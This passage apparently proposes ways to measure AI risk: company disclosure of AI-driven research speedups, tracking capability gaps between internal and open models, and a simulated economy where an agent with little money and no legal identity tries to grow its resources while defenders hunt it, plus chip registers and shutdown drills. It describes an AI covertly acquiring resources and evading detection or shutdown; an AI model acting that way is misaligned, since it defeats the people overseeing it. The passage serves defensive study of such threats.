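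Companies already have most of the information needed to estimate whether AI research by AI will widen leads. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most informative study would randomly give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare their progress. An easier substitute would be to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

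Epoch's index would measure the real gap better if outside evaluators could also test unreleased models. They could record when a company first had a capability internally, when it released a model with that capability, and when an open-weight model matched it on secret questions. If the time between the first and last of these dates grew steadily, the leaders would be pulling away even if public models stayed four months apart.

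To test how fast an AI could grow from almost nothing, researchers could build a closed economy with simulated banks, cloud companies and police, and give an agent a small sum and no legal identity. They would record how quickly its resources doubled, and whether it was still growing once the cloud companies knew to look for it. The result would be most informative if the defenders also had AIs to search for the agent. Governments could keep a register of who owns large numbers of AI chips and which models run on them. Companies could hold unannounced drills to find out how long they take to notice a misbehaving model and shut down every copy.
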